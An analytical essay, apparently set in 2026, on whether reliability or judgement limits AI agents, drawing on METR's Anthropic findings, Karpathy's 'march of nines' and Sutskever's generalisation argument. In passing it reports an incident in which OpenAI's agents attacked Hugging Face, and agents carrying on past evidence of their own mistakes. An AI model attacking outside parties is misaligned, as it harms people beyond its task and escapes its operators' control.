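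Naam goes too far in calling the charts "wrong", and he partly withdraws the claim by allowing that they may measure benchmark success correctly. Workplace records also have faults, because the tasks change from month to month and an AI often decides what counts as a success. A company could learn more by giving each new model the same hundred tasks from company files and having its staff judge the results.

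### Twice the pace without full autonomy

Agents that finish less than half of their three-hour tasks alone can still be valuable to the people who use them. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In another poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. Both questions were hypothetical, and the respondents build such agents for a living. Their use of agents is firmer evidence. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

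The strongest evidence that unreliable agents can still be very useful comes from Anthropic. METR spent months examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It had access to internal benchmark scores, figures on computing and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes it at length.

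METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR thinks AI was likely responsible for most of this acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train models, wasn't the cause. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people and less from agents contributing on their own.

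The argument is weak where it attributes the doubling of progress to AI. METR couldn't run a controlled experiment in which some teams worked without AI, and it found the staff's reports hard to interpret. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. METR says it has better evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most informative from a report of about 100 pages, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) also points out that the measured gain applies to well-specified tasks. It may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

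A doubling is at least arithmetically plausible without autonomous agents. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − a) + a / k)

times as fast. Suppose agents make 60% of a researcher's work six times as fast, with her supervision included. The work that took ten hours now takes five, four of them on things the agents don't speed up. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a computer gains from a faster part.

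Whether supervision eats up the gain depends on how long it takes to check a result. Let T be the time the person would need to do the task herself, s the agent's success rate and c the time she spends checking. If she has to start again whenever the agent fails, delegating takes her c + (1 − s)T on average. She saves time if

c < s × T.

For delegating a three-hour task to save time, checking the result must take less than 83 minutes if the agent succeeds 46% of the time, or less than 45 minutes if it succeeds 25% of the time. Someone can check a training run in a minute by reading a graph, so that task is worth delegating even to a mediocre agent. Finding a subtle fault in unfamiliar code can take longer than writing the code, which may be why researchers complain so much about slop. The rule overstates the agent's value by assuming that the person delegating catches every bad result, but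 understates it by assuming that a failed attempt is worthless to them.

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had one decision to make instead of a morning's work, and Claude could not deploy a bad repair on its own. The 26% figure weights tasks by how long people take to do them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it may be too high.

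Both companies are unusually favourable places for agents. Nearly all the work is on computers, the staff know the models' weaknesses, and they can run several agents at once without worrying much about the cost. The accountancy firm would have none of these advantages, and its partners might spend longer checking an agent's letter than they would writing it themselves.

Even at Anthropic, the speed-up from assistance alone has a limit. If agents did their 60% of the researcher's work instantly, she would still need four of the original ten hours, so she could work at most two and a half times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate in its own research to take up more and more of people's time.

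## Is reliable execution the harder remaining gap?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents do a great deal of useful work but still need people nearby. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of agent research offers one explanation. Chen and colleagues use the term "horizon gap" for the distance between what a model can do in one step and what an agent can reliably finish over many, and they call it the primary bottleneck to lasting use in the real world. The execution claim is a version of this view, and it needs four premises:

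1. General intelligence, in the sense that matters, includes finishing long tasks unattended.
2. The longer the task, the lower the error rate an agent needs.
3. Each further cut in the error rate costs about as much as the last.
4. Planning and self-verification do not supply these cuts.

### People make mistakes too

Nobody meets a strict requirement to work unattended. The skilled people METR timed finished only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At the accountancy firm, a second partner signs large payments, an auditor reads the books, and insurance covers some of what they miss. If Maria counts as generally intelligent although her colleagues check her work, it seems unfair to ask more of a machine. Interns also get plenty of supervision, and even Andrej Karpathy, whose doubts about agents come up below, set the bar at an employee or intern one would hire, according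 to Willison (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

This is a good objection to demanding perfection. But a firm's checks work only if its staff can read the work as fast as it arrives. Karpathy worried in October 2026 that people can't keep up when thousands of agents work on one project. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that people were still doing the "archeology" of an incident from months earlier, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He also thought mathematicians might need a while to get through OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

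A firm could have other agents do the checking, as long as they don't miss the same errors as the first agent. So the premise is reasonable if it requires only that an agent finish long tasks with as much supervision as a firm can provide. Firms can provide less supervision as the agents get faster.

### How far the error rate has to fall

Under the horizon formula, an agent that must succeed 80% of the time can get at most about one step in 4,500 wrong on a 1,000-step task, and about one in 45,000 on a 10,000-step task.

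An agent that can repair its errors doesn't need to be as accurate at each step, because only the errors it fails to repair make the task fail. An agent that gets one step in 1,000 wrong can still complete 1,000 steps 80% of the time if it repairs 78% of its errors. To complete 10,000 steps equally often, it would have to repair 98%. Its accuracy at each step can stay the same on the longer task, but the share of errors it leaves unrepaired has to fall about tenfold, from 22% to 2%.

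Repair helps more when only a few steps are irreversible. Take a task of 10,000 steps that includes 100 payments and messages. If the agent repairs every other kind of error, it needs to get only those 100 steps right the first time, so an error rate of one in 450 on them is enough, rather than one in 45,000 across all steps. The harness can also hold those 100 steps for an extra check. No agent repairs every other error, as the failed runs above show, but the premise is still too strong if it means that every step must become almost perfect.

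### The march of nines

The best-known argument about how much work reliability takes comes from Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress there had been a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% has its second, and so on. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. He thought his team had gained two or three nines in about five years, with more still to go.

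This made Karpathy very unimpressed by demonstrations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at the self-driving company Waymo took him on a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and he assumed the product was close. If a product needs five nines of reliability (99.999%), a demonstration that works nine times in ten is a fifth of the way there.

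Each added nine of reliability makes the horizon ten times as long. If every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy argues in his march of nines, steady work makes the horizon grow exponentially. So the continued doubling of measured horizons is roughly what we should expect if he is right, although people usually take his argument as pessimistic and the doubling looks like the obvious objection to it.

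Agents seem to have added nines of reliability faster than Tesla did. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that METR's 50% horizon doubled eight times between the release of GPT-4 and the spring of 2026, when the benchmark reached its limit, going from about four minutes to 17 hours. Eight doublings multiply the horizon by 256, which is equivalent to 2.4 nines. That took about three years, or 15 months per nine, while Tesla needed between 20 and 30 months. The comparison is crude because it assumes that a minute of human work always contains the same number of steps, each with the same risk of failure, and because Karpathy's count of nines was a guess.

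The doublings also don't show how much each added nine of reliability costs. Developers have spent more each year, so if agents gain nines at a constant pace, each one may be getting more expensive. And a longer 50% horizon doesn't mean an agent gains nines on any particular job. Naam found that at OpenAI, the 80% horizon on real work has lagged well behind the benchmarks.

Whether each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work depends on how common the rare failures are. Suppose a developer removes one kind of failure at a time, starting with the most common, and each kind is half as common as the one before. Half of all failures remain after the first removal, a quarter after the second, and an eighth after the third. Each nine then takes the same number of removals, between three and four, which fits Karpathy's claim.

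Now suppose there are more rare kinds of failure, so that 1 / (k + 1) of the failures remain after k repairs. Removing 90% of failures then takes nine repairs, removing 99% takes 99, and removing 99.9% takes 999. Each nine takes about ten times as many repairs as the last, so Karpathy's rule is far too optimistic in this case. It would be too pessimistic if one repair could remove thousands of kinds of failure together. Karpathy's premise is an experienced engineer's impression of one long project, and he offered no data to show which of these two invented distributions is closer to the truth for office work.

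### Cars and office agents

The comparison with cars works best where failure does serious harm. Karpathy puts serious software in the same class as driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. (Few people drive that much in seven years, so the figures are loose.) He added that a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make its mistake much sooner, because it never stops writing code.

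Karpathy also warned that an empty driver's seat can be deceptive, since people in remote centres may help the car. He said "we haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them" to a place where passengers can't see them. He admitted that he knew nothing about the specifics at Waymo, but it is still useful to ask whether people are helping any agent that is supposed to work alone. At OpenAI, a person stepped in during over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

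Patel raised several differences between self-driving cars and AI agents. Much of the work on cars went into recognising objects and coping with odd situations, such as somebody waving traffic down a side road, and today's models get a lot of that ability from their general training. Putting a model into a new profession might then be more like taking a working car to a new city. A car also has to react at once with a small model, whereas an office agent can think for ten minutes. Another copy of an agent is also cheap, while every car needs its own sensors. Karpathy wasn't convinced that models get so much from general training, and noted that driving is only one of the thousands of things people do. Software in general also leaves more room for things to go wrong than driving does.

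A more important difference for execution is that an agent can rehearse much of its work in a copy of the software, whereas nobody can undo a collision. Cars are therefore a good comparison for the parts of an agent's work that are hard to undo, such as payments, messages and deletions, but a rather poor one for work it can rehearse.

### What Karpathy has said since

In the same interview, Karpathy said it would take a decade to get agents that deserved the name. He changed his mind within about two months. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he allowed for "a number of asterisks". He credited better models that could stay coherent through long tasks. He described an agent that took 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard, solving problems by itself along the way, and said the same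 job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

Karpathy has worked on pretraining at Anthropic since May 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), so he now has a stake in how people see agents. He made the February statement before he joined.

Karpathy was clearly wrong about how soon agents would be useful, but less clearly wrong about nines. An agent that "basically works" might have one nine of reliability (90%) or two (99%), and a programmer who can throw away a bad dashboard doesn't need a third. Still, such a sudden change is hard to reconcile with slow progress in which every nine takes the same work. Perhaps the work had been going on for years and became visible only when agents could be left alone for half an hour. In October 2026, he was still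 saying that most professionals saw only a modest benefit. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* reports his view that the gains are clearest where people can express the work as goals, tools and results they can check.

### Reasoning already supplies some of it

The premise that planning and self-verification don't improve execution is the easiest to refute as stated. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that reasoned before answering lasted many times longer and showed no self-conditioning. Such reasoning is a modest form of planning and checking, since the model writes out intermediate steps and reviews them.

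Those who see reliable execution as the harder gap can still argue that self-verification doesn't remove enough errors. The runs where agents saw evidence of a mistake and carried on regardless are good evidence for this.

But Chen and colleagues report that how long a task an agent can complete often depends more on the harness than on the model, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A harness that isolates steps, takes votes and stores the original key of every payment improves execution without any advance in the model. If ordinary software engineering can improve execution this much, execution may well be a separate gap, but not the harder one.

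### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who left to start Safe Superintelligence, thinks unreliability is a symptom of something else. In November 2025, he described a familiar frustration to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A user points out a bug, and the model apologises and fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second, the model apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever found it strange that a model could do this and also score so well on very hard tests.

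His explanation is that developers have to choose which tasks to use for reinforcement learning, and they tend to choose ones that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. This would do little harm if the models generalised well, but he thinks they generalise "dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so.

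Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and do them reliably, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. Part of it may be what researchers call a value function, a sense of how well things are going before the result is in. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. A teenager learning to drive has the same kind of sense, and can drive after about ten hours.

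If Sutskever is right, poor generalisation also explains why each extra nine of reliability takes so much work. A learner who generalises poorly has to meet a hundred similar mistakes separately, instead of fixing one and avoiding the rest, and the rare ones take a long time to turn up. The long march of nines would then be a result of poor learning, and better learning could shorten it a great deal.

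Karpathy has since given similar examples. At an event in April 2026, recorded in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he said that a leading model of the time could restructure 100,000 lines of code but, when asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away, would recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The question takes one step, so errors building up over a long task can't explain the mistake. He says such gaps depend on whether developers can check the answers automatically and whether they care enough about a subject to train on it. For instance, he had read that GPT-4 played much better chess than its predecessor because somebody had added a huge amount of chess to the training data.

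The evidence for Sutskever's diagnosis is mostly anecdotes and analogies, and he declined to say what a better way of learning might be. His diagnosis is also a year old, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of hidden games in fewer moves than people, though training on similar games may have helped. The low success rates on some kinds of everyday coding at OpenAI fit his account less well, because developers have trained models on code more than on almost anything else.

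### Knowing what is worth doing

Judgement is the other candidate for the harder remaining gap. Sutskever mentioned a Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, and someone's reply: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?" Two groups of Princeton's agents did all the engineering for their research projects but still wrote papers that the reviewers rejected.

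Karpathy moved towards this view in 2026. In April he compared agents to interns who remember every detail of a software library. People, he said, remain in charge of taste, judgement and "a little bit of oversight". He doesn't think this division of work has to last. He expects developers will eventually be able to make almost everything checkable, even writing, perhaps by having a council of models judge the results. That would work only if the judges didn't share the blind spots of the model that did the writing.

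Judgement and generalisation overlap, since an agent with good judgement about software but not about letters has failed to generalise. Graded examples from experts might be enough to fix poor judgement in a particular field, but to fix poor generalisation, developers need a better way for agents to learn.

### Giving the agent the plan

It can help to tell these diagnoses apart if we imagine giving an agent the right plan and a clear test of success for a task it failed, then letting it try again. If it still fails, the gap was in execution. If it succeeds, it had been missing the plan or the judgement to see what would count as success.

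Karpathy described a relevant failure at the April event. He had an agent build MenuGen, an app that adds pictures of the dishes to a photographed restaurant menu. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent decided to match payments to accounts by email address. Many people use one address for Google and another for payments, so a customer could pay and receive no credits.

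The right plan and its test are both simple. The plan is to give every user a permanent ID and attach each purchase to it, and the test is to sign in with one email address, pay with another, and see whether the credits arrive. Karpathy didn't describe a second attempt, but an agent of 2026 would very probably pass, since this is a standard piece of programming and he was already trusting agents with much larger ones. The agent in his example doesn't seem to have made a mistake in carrying out its plan. The plan itself was bad, so on this evidence the gap was in planning or judgement.

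One could find out which by giving the agent the test without the plan. If it then replaced the email addresses with IDs, it could already design the feature and had only missed the case of a customer with two addresses. But someone has to think of that customer to write the test, so whoever supplies the test also supplies much of the judgement.

The experiment needs some care to be fair. If the plan spells out every keystroke, its author has done part of the agent's work. If the agent lacks the skill for one of the steps, its failure isn't evidence about how it handles long tasks, so each step should be tested separately first. The whole task should also be run more than once, because an unreliable agent will sometimes succeed. For some work, nobody can write the whole plan in advance. When a supplier's reply changes what should happen next, the agent has to replan mid-job, and LeCun's doubts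 about whether it can predict the effects of its actions become relevant.

The Tower of Hanoi and running-sum tests were versions of this experiment, and execution was the gap in both. Within months, a carefully designed harness had largely closed that gap for the Tower of Hanoi, even with a cheap model. No harness has done anything comparable for choosing a research question. So where people can supply the plan and the test, engineers already have effective ways to improve execution, and getting an agent to come up with the plan and the test itself is often the harder problem. Execution may still be the harder part of making a payment that nobody can reverse, because even a perfect plan won't help if the agent types in the wrong account number.
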